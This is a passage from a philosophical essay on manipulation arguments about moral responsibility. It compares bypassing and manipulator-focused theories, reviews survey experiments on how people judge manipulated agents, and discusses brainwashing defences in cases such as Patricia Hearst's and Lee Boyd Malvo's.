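Bypassing is one explanation of why manipulated agents are not fully responsible. The main rival explanation is that they are subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr call theories of this second kind "manipulator-focused views", and they include most of the recent explanations.

Robyn Repko Waller's version is the simplest. On her account, a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if someone else effectively intends her to perform it and intervenes to bring it about, unless she deliberately caused that person to have this intention. In Frankfurt's story, Black never intervenes, so he does not reduce Jones's blame.

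Marcela Herdova says that Ernie is Diana's tool. Diana covertly ensures that he acts as she wants, she has an interest in his doing so, and he would have acted differently if she had wanted him to. Herdova thinks that enough such features together can reduce or remove responsibility.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias give a more technical account, on which a fully responsible person must be the "causal source" of her action, meaning the earlier factor with the strongest relation to it. The relation is stronger if changing the factor would more reliably change the action, and if the relation would hold in a wider range of circumstances. Suppose that Ernie has just decided to act when his sister messages him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets his plan. His decision would then fail to produce the action. But Diana would have foreseen the message and made a different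 zygote, so her decision would still have led to what she wanted. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Diana, rather than Ernie, is the causal source of his action, whereas Bernie's action has no such planner.

These theories can explain why Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, which bypassing theories cannot. But they have trouble with Natalie, the kind woman whom an electromagnetic storm turned into a killer. If Sally is excused because another agent controlled her, Natalie seems to have no excuse. Supporters of these views are often happy to accept this, but it is hard to see why Natalie should be more to blame than Sally. Neither did anything to bring about the change, and their characters were the same both before and after it.

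### A machine that sends random signals

Xiaofei Liu uses cases without a manipulator to argue against bypassing theories. In his example, Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals give him his character and values, and prompt him to think in particular ways in particular situations. By chance, he still thinks like an ordinary person and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Under the influence of the signals, he plans and carries out White's murder.

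Liu argues that this Plum is responsible, because there is no relevant difference between him and an ordinary person in a deterministic world. He then presents a dilemma for bypassing theorists. If a bypassing theorist excuses Plum because the signals bypassed his control over his mental life, she must also excuse everyone in a deterministic world, and so give up compatibilism. If she holds him responsible, she must also hold a victim of manipulation responsible when a person sends the same signals instead of the machine, which is the hard line she wanted to avoid.

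De Marco answers that Liu has described two different cases. In the strong version, the signals suddenly reverse Plum's values in the way NFMR describes. Plum is not responsible, but this does not threaten compatibilism, since determinism doesn't prevent people from having or using the capacity to assess their values. In the weak version, the signals work more like a friend's provoking words, or like the mild urge that makes Carl want a snack. Plum is responsible, even if a person sends the signals. This is technically a hard-line reply, but few readers will find it hard to accept.

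The dilemma fails because no single version of the story supports both of its horns. For the many versions between these two, a bypassing theorist can again appeal to degrees of responsibility.

Bypassing theorists face a more difficult case when a manipulator sends Plum weak signals throughout his life, all intended to lead him eventually to kill White. Plum can easily resist each signal, and none reverses his values. If he would be responsible when the signals came from a machine, bypassing theorists must say he is responsible here too. De Marco is unsure what most people would think. We can truthfully describe Plum as someone whom another person has pushed towards murder for years, or as someone who has made a long series of choices that he controlled. De Marco also notes that advertisers and political campaigners already try to change people's attitudes through many small influences.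 If the signals came so quickly that Plum had no real opportunity to deal with their effects, the case would be more like a single large change, and bypassing theorists could excuse him.

### When the manipulators make mistakes

Manipulator-focused theories have problems even when there is a manipulator. In his version, Gideon Yaffe emphasises that a manipulator keeps track of his victim and would put her back on course if she strayed, which leaves fewer possible lives open to her. But Sally seems no more responsible if the psychologists die right after changing her values and so cannot correct her later. Yaffe could reply that they did their tracking when they planned the operation, but this requires skilled manipulators, and the psychologists might be lucky or careless.

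In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr describe several victims of manipulators. In one story, psychologists manipulate Sally, a sweet person, because they want her to kill her neighbour George, but she kills her other neighbour, Henry. In another, a novice neurosurgeon tries to turn the equally sweet Nelida into a killer and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die, and one of the survivors becomes obsessed with petting penguins. In a third, determinism is false, and Sally could choose to kill either George or his son. The psychologists hope she will choose George, but she kills the son. The table shows how the theories apply to these cases.

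| | Bypassing views | Waller | Deery and Nahmias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sally kills George, as planned** | Not responsible | Less responsible | Not fully responsible |
| **Ernie carries out Diana's plan** | No excuse | Less responsible | Not fully responsible |
| **Natalie kills after the storm** | Not responsible | No excuse | Probably no excuse |
| **Sally kills Henry by the psychologists' mistake** | Not responsible | No excuse | Unclear |
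| **Nelida kills after a lucky operation** | Not responsible | Less responsible | No excuse |
| **Sally kills George's son, which was not determined** | Not responsible | No excuse | No excuse |

It is odd to hold Sally more responsible because the psychologists failed to get what they wanted. She has the same new values whether she kills George or Henry, and she had no more opportunity to resist them. Deery and Nahmias are willing to accept some surprising verdicts about lucky manipulators. This is partly because they think surveys, including one by Murray and Lombrozo (2017), support those verdicts, although De Marco and Cyr dispute this.

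Waller's account also reduces responsibility in too many cases. If a friend notices that Carl is irritable and suggests that he eat a Snickers, the friend intends him to eat it and intervenes to bring this about. On Waller's account, Carl is therefore slightly less responsible for eating it. Waller accepts that the reduction may be very small, but her three conditions do not explain why it should be larger for Ernie.

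De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing theory has to accept a counterintuitive verdict. A compatibilist could try to avoid this by saying that both bypassing and control by another agent reduce responsibility. This would account for our judgments about both Natalie and Ernie, but the compatibilist would still need to distinguish Diana from a friend with a chocolate bar. It seems better to accept that Ernie is responsible, since he has led a normal life and the judgment that he is blameless is less secure than the judgments about Sally and Natalie.

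### If determinism is false

Stories about manipulation seem to be a problem for libertarians (incompatibilists who believe that people sometimes act freely) as well as for compatibilists. De Marco and Cyr adapt one of Mele's stories to suggest this. Their character, Paru, was as sweet as Sally until manipulators changed her in much the same way. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Up to the moment of decision, the past and the laws of nature leave it open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or become unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter and does so.

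If Paru is not responsible, determinism cannot be the reason, because she could have chosen otherwise with the past and the laws held fixed. A libertarian might object that her alternatives are very poor, since she can't decide to leave both twins alone, but he would then need to say what sort of alternatives freedom requires. The natural explanation is that manipulators gave her the values from which she chose, and a compatibilist can offer the same explanation for Sally.

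Paru's story does not help compatibilists with Ernie, though. They would need a story in which someone designs an agent before his birth, his choices are undetermined in the way libertarians require, and he still does not seem responsible. De Marco and Cyr know of only one attempt, in Cyr's 2020 paper *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, and they think it is difficult to make such an agent seem blameless. Libertarians therefore have the same trouble as compatibilists with overnight changes of values, but they may still have an advantage with designed agents.

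### Does Plum act at all?

Buckareff offers a different soft-line reply to Case 1, on which Plum does not decide to kill White. It starts from an example of Donald Davidson's, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope and knows that he could achieve this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally, because the desire caused it in the wrong way.

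The causal chain from an intention to an action can also go wrong by passing through someone else. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who detects a person's intentions and decides to produce the nerve impulses that carry them out. The person's body moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves. Buckareff argues that the same is true of Plum's decision in Case 1. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, but the neuroscientists make sure he decides the way they want, so they guide the process and he doesn't. Nobody intervenes in Case 4, so Plum guides his own deliberation there, even though earlier causes determine how it will end.

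Peacocke's neurophysiologist is not very similar to Pereboom's neuroscientists, because he produces the movement himself, whereas they press a button before Plum begins to reason and do not intervene again. Buckareff thinks it matters that the neuroscientists intend a particular decision and can guarantee it. But Diana also intends and guarantees what Ernie does, and Buckareff is unsure whether a soft-line reply is best in cases like Ernie's.

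This account does not excuse Sally. The psychologists have finished by the time she wakes up, and she then considers her new desire, forms a plan and carries it out without interference. By Buckareff's standards, she seems to kill George intentionally. To excuse her, we would still need to appeal to how she acquired her values.

### Abilities that manipulation masks

Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, allows that Plum makes a genuine decision in Case 1. A glass wrapped in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping may prevent it from breaking when dropped. Philosophers say the wrapping "masks" the glass's fragility. Abilities can be masked too. A paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight still knows how to save a dying man, but the handcuffs stop him from doing it, and he is not to blame unless he is responsible for being handcuffed. Masks come in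 degrees, since thick bubble wrap protects a glass better than thin.

Turyn argues that the neuroscientists partly mask Plum's ability to decide for reasons, while producing a decision that looks like an exercise of that ability. Plum is like a swimmer caught in a current that carries him along the same route he would otherwise have swum. His own abilities play some part in the killing, so he is partly to blame for it. In Case 2, nothing interferes with the abilities that Plum's makers gave him, and Turyn holds him responsible. Determinism is not a mask either. If it were, then whenever a fragile glass survived a fall in a deterministic world, its fragility would have been masked, even if nothing had protected the glass.

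This is a plausible way to distinguish Case 1 from Case 4, but it is harder to apply to someone whose whole system of values has been replaced. Masking a disposition leaves it in place, but the psychologists erased Sally's kindness. Turyn considers neuroscientists who implant new dispositions in Plum instead of interfering with his old ones. He answers that such drastic manipulation would face many of the objections critics raised against Pereboom's 2001 version of Case 1, in which the neuroscientists seemed to destroy Plum's agency. But those neuroscientists controlled Plum continuously, whereas Sally is left alone for the whole day. If she is still an agent, she resembles the Plum of Case 2, who acts freely from a character that other people gave him, and it is difficult to see how Turyn could excuse her.

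Suppose instead that the psychologists had only suppressed Sally's old values for a day, so that she still had them but they didn't affect her. Turyn could then perhaps say that the psychologists had masked her ability to respond to the reasons for sparing George, and that she was less to blame for killing him. But Sally would have had the same thoughts and done the same things that day, and it would be strange if her guilt depended on which method the psychologists had used.

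## Survey experiments on how people judge manipulated agents

Philosophers react differently to stories like Sally's and Plum's, and each side can suspect that the other's theories have shaped its reactions. Several researchers have therefore given similar stories to people with no stake in the debate. They mainly want to know which feature of manipulation leads people to excuse its victims. Asking people for their reasons would not settle this because, as Sripada notes, people are often bad at identifying what drives their intuitive reactions.

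### Changing one feature of the manipulator at a time

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments with 480 American participants each. They wrote six stories with the same structure. In one, Cedric is having breakfast at an outdoor bistro. A tourist who wants to kill him drops a drugged pill from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He deliberately jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies, just as the tourist had planned.

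Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible for the death, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. In Experiment 1, they compared the tourist with a pigeon that accidentally drops a nut into the coffee. The businessman would rather kill someone than let hot coffee burn him, so he jumps up and kills Cedric. Across all six stories, the average rating for the person in the businessman's position was 5.74 after an accident of this kind and 3.52 after full manipulation.

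The pigeon and the murderous tourist differ in many ways, so each of the other experiments varied only one feature. The table gives the average scores for the person in the businessman's position, with and without that feature.

| Experiment | Feature of the tourist that varies | What the businessman intends | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | Is human | Nothing; he moves by accident | 2.75 | 2.77 |
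| **3** | Acts on purpose | Only his own movement | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| **4** | Foresees what the businessman will do | Only his own movement, though he foresees the death | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| **5** | Wants the businessman to do it | The death | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| **6** | Wants Cedric to die | The death | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| **7** | Bypasses the businessman's normal reasoning | The death | 3.63 | 5.42 |

The features in Experiments 2 to 4 made no statistically significant difference. In Experiments 5 and 6, the tourist's intentions lowered the businessman's score by about half a point or less. In both versions of Experiment 7, the tourist wants Cedric dead. In one version he drops the drug, and in the other he drops a nut, knowing that the businessman will kill Cedric to avoid the hot coffee. Bypassing lowered the businessman's score by 1.79 points.

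This is good evidence that people care about a manipulator's methods as well as his aims. But the two businessmen also differ in character. A man who kills to avoid hot coffee is already callous, whereas the drugged man may have been decent until he drank the coffee. Some of the gap may therefore reflect participants' opinions of each man's character. Murray and Lombrozo acknowledge that it was hard to match the stories without introducing such differences.

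### Why the effect of bypassing runs only one way

Participants also rated the tourist. In Experiments 5 and 6, they judged him less responsible if the businessman intended Cedric's death than if he merely foresaw it. The tourist acted first, so the businessman could not have influenced him. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that two people who contribute to the same outcome can reduce each other's perceived responsibility even without manipulation. Similarly, a hockey player who deliberately deflects a teammate's shot into the net may take some of the credit for the goal.

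If this were all that happened in cases of manipulation, the tourist and the businessman should affect each other's scores about equally. They did in Experiments 5 and 6, where the two effects did not differ significantly. In Experiments 1 and 7, the only ones that involved bypassing, the tourist affected the businessman's score much more than the reverse.

Murray and Lombrozo explain this by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's mind. Someone determined to cause a death will usually find another way if his first plan fails, so the death depends more on what he wants and less on what anyone else wants. This is true of both the tourist and the businessman, so their intentions reduce each other's responsibility. But the drug also disconnects the businessman's action from his normal desires and deliberation, and the businessman can't do the same to the tourist.

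The tourist's scores in Experiment 7 were all close to 6 or higher, so the top of the scale may have hidden some of the businessman's effect on them and exaggerated the asymmetry. But this doesn't explain why bypassing lowered the businessman's score about three times as much as the tourist's murderous intention did in Experiment 6.

These results support Mele less than they seem to, because Murray and Lombrozo's explanation of them is close to Deery and Nahmias's manipulator-focused view. Separating that kind of theory from Mele's would require a story in which the drug falls into the coffee by accident, much as an electromagnetic storm changed Natalie, and none of the seven experiments includes one.

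### Manipulators who only change the situation

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested whether a manipulator's intentions matter when he does not tamper with his victims' minds. In their story, a government destroys its country's food supplies, and hungry industrial workers raid a village and kill innocent people. Some of the 78 participants read that the government had planned the raid, and the others read that it had destroyed the food by mistake. The workers know of no plan in either version, so their situation is the same. Participants blamed the workers less on average when the government had planned the raid (4.35 out of 7) than when it had not (5.32).

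In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always plans a raid on a particular village. Participants rated the workers 3.89 if they attacked that village and 4.27 if they attacked a different one. They blamed the government about equally in both versions, so they were not simply shifting blame from the workers to the government. Later studies suggested instead that people see the government as having made the workers attack when the attack matches its plan.

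This gives some support to Waller's theory, on which Sally has some excuse only if she kills the neighbour the psychologists had in mind. But the ratings for the two villages differ by only about 0.4 of a point, much too small a gap to separate having an excuse from having none.

### Bill and Dr. Z

Sripada suspected that people excuse manipulated agents because they assume that manipulation has damaged them. He gave 240 participants a story about Bill, who sees a woman he hates, Mrs. White, jogging in the park. Bill calmly weighs his options, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half the participants read that Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his upbringing so that he would want to kill her. The rest read that a family adopted Bill before Dr. Z could carry out this plan, and that Bill came to hate Mrs. White by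 chance. Among participants who read that Dr. Z had indoctrinated Bill, 36% agreed that he killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with 91% of the others.

Participants also rated statements about two kinds of damage. Some statements were about Bill's information, such as whether he had false beliefs about Mrs. White or had never learned that killing her was wrong. Others were about his "deep self", the person he truly is underneath the attitudes that Dr. Z instilled.

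Sripada used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. For example, exercise might lower blood pressure partly by helping people lose weight. If people who exercise have lower blood pressure than others of the same weight, the remaining difference is called the direct effect. Sripada found that 82% of the effect of the story's ending on free-will judgments passed through judgments about Bill's information and deep self, and that the direct effect was not significant.

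Sripada concluded that people excuse Bill because they think Dr. Z has impaired him, which compatibilists can accept as an excuse. In a second study, he told 120 people that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time, 66% said that Bill acted of his own free will. Sripada had predicted such an increase, although the figure is still well below 91%.

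### Björnsson's reworded version

Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, objects that two of Sripada's three statements about the deep self mention Dr. Z. One says that Bill "killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". A participant might agree with this because she thinks Dr. Z ultimately caused the killing, which is what worries incompatibilists. Sripada would then have counted an incompatibilist reaction as a compatibilist one.

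Björnsson reran the study without mentioning Dr. Z in those statements. He also replaced a statement about control with one about deserving punishment, and added a statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. He analysed the answers of the 301 people who passed two comprehension checks. On a combined measure of free will, responsibility and desert, participants rated Bill 5.1 if Dr. Z had manipulated him and 6.6 if not. This time the direct effect was significant and accounted for 43% of the total effect.

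Björnsson then compared statistical models that placed the judgments in different orders. Models in which people judge Bill's deep self before his freedom fitted the answers much worse than models in which they judge his deep self later. So people may say that the killing did not reflect the real Bill because they have already decided to excuse him.

The two philosophers draw opposite conclusions partly because they worded their statements differently, and Björnsson's wording is clearly better. But a direct effect does not by itself establish incompatibilism, because it includes the effects of everything the questions failed to measure. Björnsson acknowledges that participants might have been responding to bypassing or to another agent's interference, neither of which he asked about.

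He thinks that the statement about factors outside Bill's control favours the incompatibilist interpretation, since it seemed to mediate a large part of the effect. But Mele could accept the same statement about Sally, who had no control over what the psychologists did to her. He would add that they bypassed her capacities, which determinism alone does not do. Agreement with the statement therefore does not distinguish an incompatibilist from a historical compatibilist.

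Random error in participants' answers is another reason for caution. In *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, Cova simulated the answers of 200 participants for whom the story affected free-will judgments only through an intermediate judgment. When he added a little random error to the answers, the analysis wrongly found a direct effect of the story. When he added more error to the intermediate judgment, the software ranked a model with the judgments in the wrong order above the correct one.

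Cova was discussing surveys about determinism, but Björnsson used the same kind of analysis. People may also disagree about what it means to want something "deep down", which would introduce the sort of error Cova describes. The exact figure of 43% and the order of the judgments therefore deserve little weight.

In Björnsson's study, Bill's average score was well above the midpoint of 4 even when Dr. Z had manipulated him. Manipulation made participants less confident that Bill was free and responsible, but few can have excused him completely.

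### Pereboom's cases and determinism

Björnsson suspects that Bill would have scored lower if the story had made explicit that Dr. Z's plan determined what he did. In 2013, Adam Feltz tested explicitly deterministic versions of Pereboom's four cases. Björnsson reports that the agent scored 4.28 when manipulators had programmed him in advance and 4.91 when his culture had trained him. Murray and Lombrozo add that the ratings differed significantly across all four cases, and that only direct, intentional manipulation brought the agent's rating below the midpoint.

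Pereboom could reply that people are mistaken to treat these cases differently. But he relies on our reaction to Case 1, so he would need to explain why we should trust that reaction more than the others.

Feltz also found that a brain tumour reduced people's judgments of an agent's responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. A tumour is a natural cause, so this case is the closest these surveys come to Natalie's storm. The result suggests that people would hold Natalie somewhat more responsible than Sally, as manipulator-focused theories imply.

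If people excused Bill simply because earlier causes determined his action, they should excuse everyone in a deterministic world, but mostly they do not. Cova describes a survey by Nahmias and colleagues in which a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Of the participants, 83% judged Jeremy blameworthy.

Many people may not take the determinism in such stories seriously. In a later survey, only 47% of those who read about a particular agent accepted that he had no chance of acting differently. But Cova reanalysed their answers and found that roughly two thirds still held the agent responsible. Determinism alone probably does not explain why people judge Bill more leniently when Dr. Z has manipulated him.

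*The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, also based on Pereboom's cases, reports that people judge an agent less free and responsible if he is the only manipulated person in his universe than if everyone there is manipulated. They also judge him less free and responsible if he is the only person determined than if everyone is. No theory of manipulation considered so far predicts this, since neither bypassing nor control by another agent depends on what happens to other people. Participants may be comparing the agent with what is normal in his world.

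### How far these stories are from Sally's

None of these experiments tests a case like Sally's, in which an adult's values are reversed. Dr. Z shapes Bill from infancy, so Bill has no earlier adult values to lose, and NFMR does not apply to him. He is more like JoJo, the dictator's son, than Sally.

The businessman is an adult, but the drug gives him a single murderous desire, and he acts on it without reflecting on or endorsing it. He resembles Judith, who woke up with a strong desire to punch her friend. If the desire overpowers him, a structuralist can excuse him without considering his past. Murray and Lombrozo suggest something similar when they note that a manipulator must usually make an implanted desire much stronger than the victim's other desires, or isolate it from them.

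The survey studies also use "bypassing" in a different sense from Mele and De Marco. They follow Murray and Nahmias, who define bypassing as occurring when a person's actions do not causally depend on her relevant mental states, such as her beliefs, desires and deliberation. For Mele and De Marco, bypassing concerns how she acquired an attitude. Sally's killing of George depends on her beliefs, her values and considerable planning, so it counts as bypassing in the survey sense only if we ignore every mental state that the psychologists gave her. Participants who excuse the businessman because his own mind seemed to play no part might not excuse Sally.

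An experiment by Cova comes closer to a reversal of values. About 500 participants read about John, a neuroscientist who gets his aunt's neighbour to kill her so that he can inherit her money. John either takes control of the neighbour's body, gives him an irresistible urge to kill her, or pays him. The neighbour either hated the aunt or was her friend. Participants rated the neighbour's responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3.

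| | Neighbour hated her | Neighbour was her friend |
|---|---|---|
| **John controls his body** | −2.15 | −2.38 |
| **John implants an urge** | −1.08 | −1.94 |
| **John pays him** | 2.12 | 2.21 |

The neighbour's earlier attitude to the aunt mattered most when John implanted the urge. Mele would expect this, because his condition applies only if the victim's old values ruled out the action. But a deep-self theory predicts the same thing, since killing a friend conflicts with what the neighbour really cares about. A structuralist could also excuse him, because the urge is irresistible.

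To test this directly, researchers could describe Sally and Chuck as reflecting equally calmly before they kill, and ask about responsibility separately from free will. Adding Natalie's case would help show whether people are reacting to the loss of Sally's values or to the psychologists.

### How much ordinary judgments count

Surveys need to ask about moral responsibility separately from free will because Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, found that ordinary people do not think responsibility requires free will. Averaging the two ratings can hide a difference between them. In Experiment 7, the drugged person who intended the death scored 2.78 for free will but 3.58 for moral responsibility, which is only slightly below the midpoint.

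Even that average is hard to interpret. Almost everyone may have considered the drugged person partly responsible, as Cyr would, or some may have held him fully responsible while others excused him entirely, as Mele excuses Sally. The individual ratings varied widely, so participants probably disagreed a good deal.

Cova distinguishes three views of what intuitions can contribute to the debate about free will. The weakest is that they determine only which side has the burden of proof. The moderate view is that they are evidence about what is possible, though other considerations can outweigh them. The strongest is that widely shared intuitions fix what "free will" means, so a theory that ignores them is about something else. The moderate view seems the most sensible for Mele's purposes, because he wants to know whether Sally deserves blame, and a majority of survey participants could be wrong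 about that.

The quality of the evidence also depends on whether participants understand the stories and answer consistently. In *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions*, Feltz (2015) found that people's beliefs about free will in the actual world correlated only weakly (0.13) with their judgments about a hypothetical person whose action was determined. Sam Murray, commenting on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), reported that he and two colleagues had found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism.

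Sripada answers the charge that ordinary people are too unsophisticated for these stories by pointing out that many of his participants did imagine Bill as unimpaired, as incompatibilists say they should, and that those participants tended to judge that he acted freely. He also argues that incompatibilists need intuitions about manipulation. They could instead use a general argument against compatibilism to show that Bill is unfree, but that argument would apply equally to people who haven't been manipulated, and the story about Dr. Z would add nothing to it.

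Mele depends on intuitions about manipulation at least as much. He is neutral about compatibilism, so he cannot use a general argument that determinism makes Sally unfree. Björnsson suggests that the judgments of people without a theory are a useful check on philosophers, who may unconsciously focus on whatever supports their own view. If most people blamed Sally as much as Chuck, Mele would have to explain why they were mistaken, and he could not do that with another brainwashing story alone.

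## Court cases and medical reports of sudden changes in values

Nobody has done to a real person what the psychologists do to Sally in Mele's story. The closest real cases involve captives and cult members who took up the cause of the people controlling them, and patients whose behaviour changed because of a brain disease or its treatment.

### Patricia Hearst

On 4 February 1974, a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped Patricia Hearst, a nineteen-year-old newspaper heiress, from her apartment in Berkeley, California. As Ferzan recounts in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered*, the group kept her blindfolded in a bedroom closet. Two months later, she announced in a recorded message that she would stay and fight alongside her captors under the name Tania. On 15 April she helped them rob a San Francisco bank, and a month later she fired a gun at a sporting goods store so that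 a comrade could escape. She spent more than a year in hiding with revolutionaries and turned down an offer to take her home. After her arrest in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla", but she abandoned the role soon after meeting her lawyer.

This case broadly resembles Sally's one bad day, since Hearst seems to have acquired new values, committed serious crimes and then returned to her old self. But it is unclear what happened to her values, partly because she gave incompatible accounts. In a tape she made as Tania, which TIME quoted in *Is Brainwashing an Excuse?*, she called the idea that she had been brainwashed "ridiculous to the point of being beyond belief". At her 1976 trial, however, she testified that SLA members had abused her physically and sexually and had forced her to join the robbery under threat of death, according to *United States v. Hearst* (1977),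 the Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld her conviction. If that is true, she obeyed out of fear and her values may never have changed, so a structuralist can excuse her as easily as Mele can.

Hearst's lawyers also argued that the SLA had brainwashed her. In *United States v. Hearst* (1976), the trial judge allowed psychiatrists to testify about whether her captivity could have deprived her of the intent required for the crime. The defence experts included Louis West and Robert Jay Lifton, who had both studied prisoners of war. *Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination in Moral and Legal Philosophy* (Tiffany, 2022) quotes West's testimony that "for her, it was to be accepted or to be killed". This describes someone playing a part to survive rather than someone who had come to believe in revolution. The physician Joel Fort, testifying for the prosecution, argued that Hearst was the kind of person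 who would have found the SLA appealing anyway.

The jury convicted Hearst, and she received a seven-year sentence. Arens (1983), in *Psychiatric Credibility in the Patricia Hearst Case*, blames the verdict on a conflict between her two defences. Duress required the jury to see her as a reasonable person who judged correctly that she had to obey or die, whereas coercive persuasion required them to see her perceptions as badly impaired. The Ninth Circuit thought the shooting at the store tended to show that she had joined in the earlier robbery willingly, which damaged her claim of duress. But willing participation is what one would expect if her captors had changed her values. She could not rely on that explanation alone, because the court considered duress the only defence available to her.

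President Carter commuted Patty Hearst's sentence in 1979, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001, as the Clinton Library records. Neither decision shows whether she was to blame, since presidents can show mercy to guilty people.

The journalist Jeffrey Toobin, as Ferzan summarises him, doubts that the SLA was organised enough to indoctrinate anyone. In his view, its members talked a great deal, and Hearst, who had to listen, began to think some of it made sense. If so, she did use her capacity to assess her values. But she was hearing only one side, from people who might kill her if she disagreed. It is unclear from the definition of bypassing whether it covers someone who reflects under such conditions.

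### Coercive persuasion as a legal defence

The legal scholar Richard Delgado wanted the law to recognise a separate defence for people like Hearst. Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. In *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (1978), Delgado argued that captors can implant this state of mind through brainwashing, and that the victim should then have a defence because the guilty intent is not really her own.

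Existing defences do not fit brainwashed defendants well. Duress usually requires an immediate threat, but Emory (2010) points out in *Losing Your Head in the Washer* that these defendants tend to commit their crimes after the initial coercion has ended. Insanity requires a mental illness or defect, which the defendant may not have. Robinson (2011) explains in *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?* that traditional theories of excuse rule out a brainwashing defence because the offender's understanding and self-control are intact at the time of the crime. In this respect, the criminal law is mostly consistent with the structural view.

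Ferzan reports two objections that Joshua Dressler made in 1979 to the defence Delgado proposed. One was that it would excuse too many people, such as a man who kills polluters after someone indoctrinates him into caring about the environment. The other was that it would be arbitrary to excuse only victims of coercion, since poverty and childhood abuse also give people beliefs and desires they did not choose. All beliefs have causes, and Dressler denied that this excuses people who act on them.

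A bypassing theorist can answer the first objection fairly well. Caring about rivers does not by itself make killing attractive, so the man's crime also depends on a willingness to kill, which may already have been his own. The second objection is harder to answer. Bypassing theorists do not excuse people merely because their values have causes, but a child who grows up with abuse may also acquire values before she can assess them. Ferzan makes a similar point by asking why Hearst's beliefs were less her own than those of Angela DeAngelis, a former head cheerleader who became political at college and later joined the SLA. The best answer seems to be that DeAngelis was free to walk away and listen to other people while she was forming her beliefs. Michael Moore suggested something like this in 1993, when he wrote that Hearst deserved a defence because she had lacked a fair chance to integrate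 her new beliefs into her character or reject them.

This reasoning would excuse the first bank robbery more readily than anything Hearst did a year later, when she could have left. Tiffany proposes excusing her on a different basis, that coercion can deprive someone of a fair opportunity to avoid ignorance of what is morally wrong. The law could then expand existing defences, such as insanity, to cover her without having to decide whose values she had.

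Courts have shown little interest in any of these proposals. Emory describes the case of Lee Boyd Malvo, a teenager who joined an older man, John Muhammad, in a series of sniper killings around Washington in 2002. Malvo pleaded insanity. His experts testified that Muhammad had isolated him, controlled his diet and sleep, and made him watch violent videos until he could no longer resist commands. The prosecution pointed out that Malvo had expressed revulsion at Muhammad's plans and had been suicidal, which suggested he knew the plans were wrong. The jury convicted him.

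If Malvo was still horrified by the killings, Muhammad had not fully replaced Malvo's values, and Malvo was more like someone who acts against his own judgment than like Sally.

*Between Belief and Delusion* (2016) reviews American appeal cases involving cults and murder. A search found 398 cases, of which eight met the review's criteria. Defendants pleaded insanity in four of the eight, and all four pleas failed. But most American jurisdictions do not allow prosecutors to appeal against an insanity acquittal, so a search of appeals would miss most successful pleas. In one of the eight cases, Jacques Robidoux received a life sentence for starving his baby son to death in obedience to a supposed revelation. A court acquitted his wife of murder, partly because a psychologist testified that the sect had psychologically battered her, and convicted her only of assault and battery.

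In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal court in California excluded expert testimony that the Church of Scientology had used thought reform on a man accused of fraud. The experts claimed that persuasion could overcome a person's will without physical force, and that they could determine how much of it a particular person could withstand. The judge accepted that a mugger with a knife can overcome someone's will, but found no scientific consensus on whether persuasion alone can do so or how to measure it. The ruling leaves open whether anyone has had their values changed in this way.

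### How lasting the changes were

The idea of brainwashing became popular because of American prisoners in the Korean War, some of whom seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. The journalist Edward Hunter claimed that sophisticated techniques of mind control had overcome their judgment. Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein studied former prisoners more carefully and concluded that coercive persuasion exists.

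Schein's findings were less dramatic than Hunter's: he reported in 1956 that the Chinese programme had got many prisoners to collaborate but had converted very few. People who sign a confession to get food or avoid punishment need not believe it. Of the more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived captivity, 21 refused to go home, and most of those 21 later left China. Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners who had been through thought reform in Chinese prisons, and only a few had come out as apparent converts.

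Research on religious groups supports the same conclusion. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, which critics often accused of brainwashing. About nine in ten did not join, and most who joined left within two years.

Given these findings, probably no one had a reliable method of replacing people's values. A few people may still have changed deeply, and some who left a movement may once have believed in it. But if prisoners and recruits often returned to their old outlook, their old values had probably survived in some form, whereas the psychologists in Mele's story erase Sally's values.

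### Tumours, drugs and electrodes

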